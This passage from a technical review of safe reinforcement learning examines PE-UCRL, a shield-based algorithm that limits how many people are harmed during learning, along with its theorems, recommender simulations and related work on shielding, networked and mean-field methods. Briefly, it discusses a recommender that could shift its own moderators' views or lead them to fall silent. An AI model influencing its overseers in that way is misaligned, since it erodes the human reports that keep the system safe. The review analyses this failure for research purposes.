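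2. It pools the observations from all cells into one set of estimates, with a range of plausible values for each transition probability.
3. When a regulator reports a state as unsafe, it removes the actions and transitions that lead there from its models. Because regulators are consistent, it never has to restore them.
4. It adds a bonus to the reward of states about which regulators have so far been silent, then calculates the best policy under the most favourable plausible model. This is the target policy.
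5. A *shield*, a component that checks a policy against a safety rule before it is used and blocks what fails, goes through the cells in random order. It switches one cell at a time to the target policy and checks the rule under the least favourable plausible model. If the rule still holds, the cell keeps the new policy. Otherwise, it goes back to its previous one.
6. The algorithm runs the resulting policy until it has gathered enough new data or a new report leads it to remove something else from its models. It then returns to step 4.

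The bonus can exceed ordinary rewards, which are at most 1. With 125 joint states, 8 joint actions and a 5% permitted chance of failure, the formula gives a bonus of 7.8 at step 1,000 for a state-action pair that the agent has never tried. After 100 visits without a report, the bonus would be 0.78. The algorithm therefore seeks out states whose safety nobody has assessed, and only the shield limits how many people it takes there.

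Suppose the shield must keep the chance that at least one cell is unsafe two steps from now to at most 50%. In the worst case consistent with the data, the target policy gives each cell a 30% chance of being unsafe by then, while the old policy carries no risk. The chance that at least one cell is unsafe is then 30% with one cell on the target policy and 1 − 0.7² = 51% with two, so the shield allows only one. If further data reduce the worst case to 20% per cell, the chance with three cells is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%, and the shield can allow all three.

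This resembles a phased release in which the size of each stage depends on the evidence. The rule limits the chance of harm at a given time, but not the total loss. The random order gives every cell a chance of going first, but the algorithm keeps no record of which cells have already borne the risk, so the same cell could go first several times.

Åslund and Lomuscio add another random element, which they say speeds up learning. When a cell is in its starting state and still on the initial policy, the shield sometimes keeps it on that policy without testing the target policy. The probability of this is 1 on the first such occasion, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on.

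### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem guarantees that, under the three assumptions above, PE-UCRL obeys the rule throughout learning with probability at least 1 − δ, where the operator chooses δ in advance. This guarantee covers only harms that a regulator might report, since everything else counts as safe in the model. It also doesn't make harm unlikely if the rule is loose. With the one-half rule and δ = 5%, the operator can be 95% confident of keeping to a limit that allows frequent harm.

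Planning time is polynomial in n × |S|² × |A|, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of *joint* states and actions. This product is 375,000 for the three cells above and about 10¹⁸ for ten such cells. If each cell's policy depended only on that cell's own state, a program could check every cell separately and combine the results, as in the example with 30% risks. The theorem's time bound does not account for this shortcut.

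The second theorem covers learning. It needs the same three assumptions and four more:

- *State transience invariance*: whatever a cell's state and the action taken on it, the cell has some chance of moving to a state that regulators would not report as unsafe.
- *Communication*: some policy can take the population from any joint state to any other in a finite expected time. The *diameter* D is the expected time for the hardest such journey under the best policy for it.
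- *A suitable trade-off between exploration and restriction*: the rule must guarantee that, for every joint state and every cell, some regulator could at some time report that cell as safe. The total reward must also rise whenever one cell's reward rises and no other cell's falls.
- *Complete reporting*: for every state a cell can be in, there is some situation in which a regulator might report it as safe or unsafe.

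Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret after a large number of steps T is at most about

D × |S| × √(|A| × T),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Regret here means the loss compared with the best policy that avoids the unsafe states. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero.

Some form of the third extra assumption is necessary. Åslund and Lomuscio give the example of a single cell with a rule so strict that the agent cannot explore, so no algorithm can learn the best policy. The fourth assumption rules out regulators who are always silent, because the agent would then never learn what is harmful.

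### A saving that the bound does not show

The regret bound uses joint states and actions, as it would if the algorithm ignored the cells. For the three cells in the table, |S| × √|A| is 125 × √8, or about 354. For one cell, it is 5 × √2, or about 7. The diameter makes the difference larger, because the time several cells take to reach a given combination of states can grow as the product of the times for each cell. If each cell has a diameter of 20, the joint diameter could be around 20³ = 8,000.

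Talebi and colleagues prove a much better bound for a related problem, a factored MDP made up of completely independent parts, where the reward is the average of the parts' rewards. The regret of their algorithm, DBN-UCRL, is at most the sum of the regrets it would incur in the separate parts, and each term depends only on one part's states, actions and diameter.

| Bound for three cells | Rough size | Steps before the bound falls below T |
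|---|---|---|
| Joint states and joint diameter | 2.8 million × √T | 8 trillion |
| Sum over the cells | 420 × √T | 180,000 |

A bound above T is uninformative when rewards are between 0 and 1, so the joint bound would be useless for any real service.

PE-UCRL may well learn much faster than its bound suggests, since it pools observations from all the cells, but Åslund and Lomuscio do not prove how much faster. Talebi and colleagues' result does not establish this either, because their problem has no safety rule. A rule about the number of unsafe cells links the cells even if their dynamics are independent, since whether one cell can try a new policy depends on how risky the other cells' policies are. Talebi and colleagues' theorem also lets the parts have different dynamics, so it does not include the additional speedup from pooling observations across cells.

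### The recommender simulations

Åslund and Lomuscio tested PE-UCRL on two simulated recommender systems with three cells each: an ordinary user, a child and a moderator. The system can push them towards more or less extreme views. The most extreme content earns the highest reward, but the moderator is most likely to report it. In the *reset variant*, everyone eventually returns to their starting views under every policy, as they might through the influence of schools or established news outlets. In the *deadlock variant*, a person who reaches the most extreme state stays there permanently.

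The second theorem does not apply to the deadlock variant, because nobody can return from the most extreme state. This difficulty is common. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most guarantees for exploration assume *ergodicity*, which roughly means that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. That assumption fails for a machine that can break, and it may fail for a person whose views have hardened.

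PE-UCRL followed the one-half rule, which PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, verified during the simulations. Its four rivals had different restrictions:

- Cellular UCRL pools data from all cells in the same way but has no shield and doesn't avoid reported harms.
- A method called Nation-like has a 20% chance of updating its policy every 50 steps. It has no formal guarantee.
- Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, discourages actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals, in this case ten random ones.
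- AlwaysSafe/PSO must never alter the child's cell.

Each result is an average over at least 20 runs. Harm is the share of cells in an unsafe state, whether or not the moderator reports it.

| Method | Reset variant | Deadlock variant |
|---|---|---|
| PE-UCRL | low harm that falls further; approaches the best reward | harm stays at a level the researchers consider acceptable |
| Cellular UCRL and Nation-like | high harm | harm approaches its maximum |
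| AUP and AlwaysSafe/PSO | acceptable harm; reward stays below the best | limited harm |

Staying safe slowed PE-UCRL's learning, and in the reset variant it did worse than AlwaysSafe/PSO in the early steps. The resets also helped PE-UCRL by letting it observe the same transitions many times. Åslund and Lomuscio suggest that encouraging the agent to keep a way back to its starting state might remove the need for resets, but they did not test this.

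The comparison depends heavily on the rules as well as the algorithms. AlwaysSafe/PSO could not optimize its reward from the child, so its lower total is unsurprising. PE-UCRL's rule covered the class "all" and gave the child no extra protection. A platform that wanted to protect children would need a rule like the second one in the earlier table, and that rule might reduce PE-UCRL's advantage.

This is a workshop paper, and its experiments are toy examples. Three cells are too few to show whether the method works for a population, and the researchers built the simulations to fit their own model because existing test problems didn't fit it. They also assumed that recommenders polarise people, while noting that there is little consensus on the size of this effect.

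Another problem is that moderators are cells too, so the recommender can change their views, and their reports depend on their own state. The consistency assumption prevents a moderator with extreme views from calling something safe that others would call unsafe, but it does not prevent that moderator from falling silent. Åslund and Lomuscio suggest further work on regulators who disagree or whom the agent manipulates.

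### Protecting some variables entirely

Åslund and Lomuscio adapted the rule against altering the child's cell from two earlier methods, AlwaysSafe and the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues. The two methods normally differ, but in a cellular MDP they lead to the same behaviour. Because the cells are independent, the recommender can affect the child only by acting on the child directly.

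This kind of protection is simple and doesn't depend on reports from regulators. But a recommender that can never alter a child's state also can't improve it, just as excluding frail patients from a drug trial keeps them from benefiting from the treatment.

The original *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) is more flexible. It gives each action a cost as well as a reward and limits the expected total cost. Its algorithm needs an accurate model of everything that affects the cost, but not of the rest of the environment. For a robot arm that might overheat, it would need a model of how recent movements affect the motor's temperature, but not the location of the arm's target.

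One of their test problems shows how ordinary optimism can lead an agent to exceed a cost limit. The agent has a 90% chance of reaching a state in which one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.1. The agent can therefore choose that action on at most 0.1/0.9 = 11.1% of its visits. Suppose an optimistic algorithm's range of plausible values for the chance of reaching the state still extends down to 60%. The algorithm would use that value and choose the action on 0.1/0.6 = 16.7% of visits, making the true expected cost 0.15, or 50% over the limit.

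AlwaysSafe avoids this by keeping a cautious policy in reserve, which it calculates from the known model of costs alone. It also searches for a more rewarding policy and tests it against every plausible model of the environment. Its most successful version lowers the planning cost limit until the new policy passes this test, and uses the cautious policy if none passes. Simão and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost never exceeds the original limit during learning.

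AlwaysSafe was tested on three small problems, with 100 runs of each. On a grid where the agent had to walk past a cliff, a standard optimistic algorithm exceeded the limit on expected cost for hundreds of episodes, while AlwaysSafe never did and also lost less reward. But the limit applies to an average, so a single episode can still go far over it.

An operator who already understands what causes harm can use AlwaysSafe without starting from a safe policy. PE-UCRL can respond to harms nobody anticipated, but only if a regulator notices them and the operator starts with a safe policy.

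### Other work on shields

Most shields check individual actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *pre-shielding*, which gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, from *post-shielding*, which replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. PE-UCRL's shield instead checks a whole policy before any cell uses it.

A shield's guarantee is relative to its model of the world, so it doesn't cover risks from anything the model leaves out. A cellular MDP, for example, leaves out any influence that users have on each other.

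Könighofer and colleagues also describe how risk can accumulate. Suppose an agent must keep its chance of disaster over four steps to at most 10%, and at each step it can choose between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk. A shield could allow the risky action at the first step, because the agent can still choose harmless ones afterwards. If the shield ignores past risks, it can allow the risky action at every step for the same reason. An agent that took it all four times would have a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of disaster. To prevent this, the shield has to keep track of the risks the agent has already taken.

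Current shields can reportedly handle models with billions of states, but 13 cells with five states each already have 1.2 billion joint states. Designers can leave out features that don't affect safety, though this would not help much if every person's state affected safety.

A learning algorithm that works without a shield also works with a fixed one, because the fixed shield becomes part of the environment. PE-UCRL's shield changes as data accumulate, so this argument does not apply to it, and Åslund and Lomuscio had to prove convergence separately.

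The closest recent work is *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026). Like PE-UCRL, its method estimates a range for each transition probability and uses PRISM to rebuild the shield as the ranges narrow. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a *robust* shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the 10% figure and allows it. The method does not need a safe initial policy, but the designer has to specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

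Brorholt and colleagues found that a robust shield could stop the agent from exploring large parts of the environment, including parts that were safe. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield at 5% of steps and choose any action at random. This helps it learn, but the method then can't guarantee safety during training. PE-UCRL guarantees safety during training under its own assumptions, but can take longer to learn.

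They ran 100 repetitions of each setting in five simulated environments. The next table shows results from two of them.

| Method | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive shield, looking 75 steps ahead | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| Adaptive shield, looking 100 steps ahead | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |

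At the crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, but one that looked 100 steps ahead did not. The rule in Åslund and Lomuscio's simulations looks only two steps ahead, so it could miss harms that take longer to develop, as many effects of a feed would.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) requires more work from human experts. An expert proves in advance that a controller is safe for any values of certain unknown quantities within given bounds, and the system narrows those bounds as it collects data. For example, if a train is travelling at 30 metres per second and its brakes are guaranteed to slow it by only 0.5 metres per second every second, the shield must allow 30²/(2 × 0.5) = 900 metres for it to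 stop. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.75, the shield needs to allow only 600 metres and can let the train accelerate for longer. The method requires that new knowledge never turn a state previously considered safe into an unsafe one. It works for train brakes because engineers understand their physics well, but few operators could write comparable equations for users' opinions.

Dividing up shields can also make them manageable. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) computes a shield for each part of the environment and allows only actions that all the relevant shields permit. In one small test, this reduced a model from 37 states to 26 but increased the computing time from one second to two.

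If each agent has a separate shield and the shields cannot communicate, they also have to block some actions that would be safe if the agents coordinated (*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Suppose a rule lets either of two people try a new treatment, but not both at once. Separate shields could allow the treatment only for a person chosen in advance, since otherwise both might receive it. PE-UCRL uses one central shield for all cells, so it can give the treatment to either person and choose differently next time.

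## Safety when the cells influence one another

PE-UCRL's safety guarantee assumes that one person's next state never depends on anyone else's state or treatment. Åslund and Lomuscio note that many existing test environments only approximate this condition, and leave the approximate case to future work. The condition is false on a social network, because users read one another's posts. A shield can then calculate every risk in its model correctly and still allow a policy that harms far more people than the rule permits.

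### How one harm becomes ten

Suppose a new feed turns one user abusive, and each person harmed goes on to harm r others on average. The first person harms r people, who harm r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

| r | Expected total from one harm | Direct harms allowed if the total must average at most 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 24 |
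| 0.5 | 2 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 1 or more | no limit except the size of the population | none |

If a shield's model sets r to zero but r is really 0.9, a limit of one harmed person allows an expected ten. The error is in the model, not in the program that checks the rule. An operator who knows r can tighten the limit, as in the last column. But when r is close to 1, a small error in it has a large effect, and the expected total doubles between 0.9 and 0.95.

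A small pilot will often miss the problem. If r is 0.9 and the number of people each person harms follows a Poisson distribution, the harm stops with the first person 41% of the time. It spreads to more than ten people about 17% of the time, and those cases account for most of the total harm. If r is 1.5 and people mix at random, 42% of outbreaks die out early, while the rest reach about 58% of the population.

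A rule that accounts for contagion can still miss most of the harm if it looks only a short way ahead. With r at 0.9 and one time step for each round of harm, the expected total two steps after the first harm is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, out of an eventual 10, so nearly three quarters of the harm comes later.

### A feed, a shop and a vaccine

Whether a price setter can treat its customers as independent depends on its stock and its size. A shop with full shelves can charge one customer 80 cents more for eggs without affecting the next customer. If only one box is left, a low price for one shopper may leave the next with none. A seller large enough to move market prices also affects people who never shop there.

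Independence also fails in a vaccine programme, but mostly to people's benefit, since vaccinating one person protects others. A model without contagion therefore understates the danger of withholding the vaccine. Side effects usually affect only the person vaccinated. The oral polio vaccine is an exception, because its weakened virus can pass to other people and, very rarely, regain the ability to cause paralysis.

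Interference also undermines the assumption that the initial policy is safe. When the new policy looks too risky for someone, the shield leaves that person on the old one, which is supposed to keep them safe. But a friend with the new feed can still harm a user with the old one. The assumption also fails for any vaccine programme while the disease is circulating, because some people will fall ill whatever the programme does.

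The table gives a rough judgment for each case, based on argument and not on field tests.

| Premise | Feed | Price setter | Vaccine programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do not affect one another | fails | roughly holds for a small, well-stocked shop | fails |
| Regulators agree on what is harmful | often fails | fails across jurisdictions | mostly holds |
| The policy cannot influence regulators | fails if moderators use the feed | mostly holds | mostly holds |
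| Someone reports every kind of harm | fails for slow or private harms | fails for hidden price differences | holds for obvious reactions, less so for delayed ones |
| The initial policy is safe | doubtful | plausible for one public price | fails while the disease circulates |

### Regulators who disagree or stay silent

PE-UCRL permanently rules out any state that a regulator reports as unsafe. If moderators disagree about satire or political insults, the strictest one therefore gets a veto over what everybody sees. An honest mistake also rules out a state permanently. If moderators wrongly flag a harmless state 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of being ruled out within 100 reviews. Requiring two flags would reduce this to 26%, but a harmful state would then remain available until it had been flagged twice.

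Disagreement matters less if it concerns what to do about a harm. In March 2021 several European countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots, while the European Medicines Agency maintained that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Everyone agreed that blood clots were harmful, but they disagreed about what had caused the clots and how much risk was acceptable. The safety rule is meant to settle the second question.

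A moderator who uses the feed may also get used to what it shows. Suppose a moderator reports a harmful state 20% of the time at first, but only 2% of the time after months of similar content. The chance that 20 encounters produce no report rises from about 1% to 67%. This can happen even if the feed treats moderators like any other user. A platform could reduce the problem by employing reviewers who don't use the feed, or by keeping moderators' own feeds out of the learning system.

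Regulators never learn of some harms, so those harms don't count towards the limit. Instacart's shoppers could not report unequal prices, because each of them saw only one price. A moderator who reads posts won't notice that a user has stopped sleeping. Reports may also come late. If each harmed person has a 10% chance of prompting a report, the first report comes, on average, with the tenth person harmed.

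### Larger cells

One fix is to draw each cell around people who affect one another, such as a household, a school or a village. Suppose each harmed person harms an average of 0.8 others in the same village and 0.1 elsewhere, so r is still 0.9. The first harm then leads to an expected 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 harmed people in that village, including the first. They harm an average of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 people in other villages, where the process starts again. The expected number of affected villages is therefore 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

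A limit of one affected village is then wrong by a factor of two, compared with a factor of ten for a limit of one affected person. The expected number of people harmed is still ten, so larger cells make the count more accurate without preventing any harm. They also work only if fairly little harm crosses their borders. If each person harmed 0.2 people outside the village instead of 0.1, each affected village would affect one more on average, and only the size of the population would limit the spread.

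Larger cells, like larger clusters, make trials coarser. If each cell is a town of 10,000, the smallest trial exposes 10,000 people, and its result may reflect something peculiar to that town. A joint model of a town would also be far too large to learn. A designer could instead describe the town by a few summary statistics, such as the share of users who have received abuse, but would have to show that nothing else about the town affects safety.

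### Cells in software

Engineers also use "cell" to mean a part of a computer system that is isolated to contain faults. *What is a cell-based architecture?*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, compares the design to a ship with watertight compartments. Each cell is a complete copy of the service that handles some customers and shares no state with the others. A thin routing layer sends each request to the right cell. If ten cells share 100 requests equally and one fails, the other 90 go through.

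AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* lists the faults that dividing servers into cells keeps from spreading from one cell to another, including bad updates, corrupted data and "poison pill" requests that trigger a failure. Engineers can also phase a release by updating one cell first and reversing the update if it fails.

Those borders don't stop users from affecting one another. If a social network assigns its users to ten cells at random, about 90% of a typical user's friends will be in other cells. If the feed makes people in one cell more abusive, their abuse will reach readers in all ten, even if every server works perfectly. AWS advises dividing the workload to minimise interactions between cells, and suggests customer ID as one basis. A platform that wanted to contain social harm would have to divide its users by community instead, and give each community's cell its own version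 of the policy.

### Influence that fades with distance

Where no border contains the spillovers, an operator may still be able to ignore people who are far enough away. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, study agents in a network. Each agent's next state depends on its own state and action and on its neighbours' states. Let Qᵢ be the total future reward that agent i can expect, given everyone's current state and action. The *exponential decay* condition is that changing the states and actions of everyone more than κ links away from i changes Qᵢ by at most

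c × ρ^(κ+1),

for every distance κ, where c is a constant and ρ is less than 1.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the operator discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, the condition always holds with ρ = γ and c = 1/(1 − γ). Influence takes at least one step to cross each link, so distant effects arrive late and are heavily discounted.

This bound offers little reassurance about safety. With γ = 0.99, changing everyone more than five links away could alter Qᵢ by 94 out of a possible 100. The bound falls below 1 only at 458 links, but most users of a large social network are only a few links apart. A lower γ tightens the bound only by giving less weight to later harms.

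Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, remove the discount and consider the long-run average reward. Decay is then no longer automatic. Let Cᵢⱼ be the most that a change in j's current state can alter the probability of any event in i's next state, and let Cᵢᵢ be the same for a change in i's own state and action. Decay holds if, for every agent i,

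Cᵢ₁ + Cᵢ₂ + … + Cᵢₙ ≤ ρ < 1.

For example, suppose that in an epidemic an infected person recovers with probability 0.5 at each step, and each infected neighbour has a 10% chance of infecting a healthy person. A person's own health contributes 0.5 to the sum and each neighbour contributes 0.1. The condition holds with four neighbours, where the sum is 0.9, but fails with five, where it reaches 1.

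In this example, the condition amounts to keeping r below 1. An infection lasts two steps on average, so someone with four neighbours infects at most 4 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 others on average. One infection therefore leads to at most five on average, counting the first. With five neighbours, r can reach 1. Vaccinations that cut the 10% chance to 2% would allow up to 24 neighbours. But the condition must hold for every action the algorithm might choose, so the operator can't rely on vaccinations that the algorithm might withhold.

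On a less even network, the condition can hold while a single harm spreads widely, because it limits the influence each person receives but not the influence they have on others. Suppose a celebrity has a million followers, and each follower receives influence of 0.5 from their own state and 0.1 from the celebrity. The sum for each follower is 0.6, which meets the condition, but a policy that pushes the celebrity towards harmful posts could harm up to 100,000 followers in one step. A safety rule that counts harmed people would therefore also need to limit outgoing influence.

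### The cost of looking further

Decay allows an algorithm to learn about each agent from its neighbourhood alone, but neighbourhoods grow quickly. If everyone has ten neighbours and the network has no loops, there are 11 people within one link, 101 within two and 911 within three. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems* (2020) points out that the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood. If each person has two possible states, 11 people have 2,048 joint states and 101 people have about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

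In *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) replace the full table of values with a simpler formula. Larger neighbourhoods then reduce the error from ignoring distant agents but may increase the error from the formula.

They also show that agents who learn separately can settle on a lower reward than they could earn together. Suppose two agents each choose *a* or *b*, and together earn 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b* and 0 otherwise. If each chooses *a* less than a third of the time, each does better by choosing *b* more often, so they end up both choosing *b* and earning 1 instead of 2. A central operator could avoid this by comparing the joint choices, if there are few enough to compare.

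Methods with safety constraints can also rely on agents' influence on one another weakening with distance. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that this decay is exponential. It gives every agent its own constraint, which protects individuals better than a limit on the average. The algorithm approaches a policy that small changes cannot improve, and halving the remaining error takes about 11 times as much data. The paper does not prove that the constraints hold during learning, whereas PE-UCRL's theorem proves this for independent cells.

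### Limits on the whole population

Sometimes, as when shoppers want the last box of eggs, it matters how many people do something but not who they are. *Mean-field* models simplify such cases by replacing the list of individual states with the share of the population in each state. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts mean-field models with network models, which can keep track of who is linked to whom. A mean-field model therefore suits a large market better than a friendship network.

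Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*, apply the idea to a ride-hailing fleet. An algorithm that aimed only to serve as many passengers as possible would send empty cars to busy districts, so they require a minimum level of service across residential areas. In a simulation based on data from Shenzhen, the method scaled to tens of thousands of vehicles. Their earlier algorithm, Safe-M³-UCRL, is closer to PE-UCRL because it keeps to a population-wide constraint while it learns how the system behaves. But the ride-hailing model assumes that vehicles are interchangeable and go wherever the platform sends them, so it poorly describes people using a feed.

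A policy that meets a limit on average can still break it about half the time. *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (Fu and Dubey, 2026) simulates a fleet of electric cars in which at most half should fast-charge at once, with up to a 30% chance of exceeding that limit allowed at each step. A standard mean-field method produced a policy under which exactly half the fleet would fast-charge on average. At the worst time step, the fleet exceeded the limit in 45% to 52% of runs, and larger fleets did no better.

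Fu and Dubey's method leaves a margin of at least √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations below the limit, where δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. For δ = 30%, this is 1.53 standard deviations. If 100 cars each decide independently whether to fast-charge, the planned share can be at most about 42%, or 49% with 10,000 cars. In the simulations, the margin reduced violations to 8% or less for fleets of 50 or more cars. It lowered the reward by 8% with 50 cars and by 4% with 200.

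The margin shrinks because independent variation averages out in a large fleet. It would not shrink in the same way if a cold night led all the drivers to charge at once, or if the operator's model were wrong about every car in the same way. Fu and Dubey leave these common shocks to future work, along with cases where one car's state affects how another's changes.

### Promises between agents

Some safety rules apply to several people or machines together and can't be split into a separate limit for each. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes such rules as a hard problem and gives the example of avoiding collisions, which depends on where several agents are at once.

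One approach is to require each agent to meet a guarantee that the others can rely on. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), the guarantees form a chain, as in a line of cars with automatic cruise control. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lets agents rely on one another in a circle by checking all the guarantees together before any agent acts. A bandit algorithm then chooses among the sets of guarantees that pass, so learning can improve the reward without weakening the safety rule.

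These methods suit agents whose actions the operator controls. Two clinics could promise never to try the same new treatment in the same week, and a shield could enforce that promise. A platform can promise things about which posts it recommends, but not about what its users say to one another.
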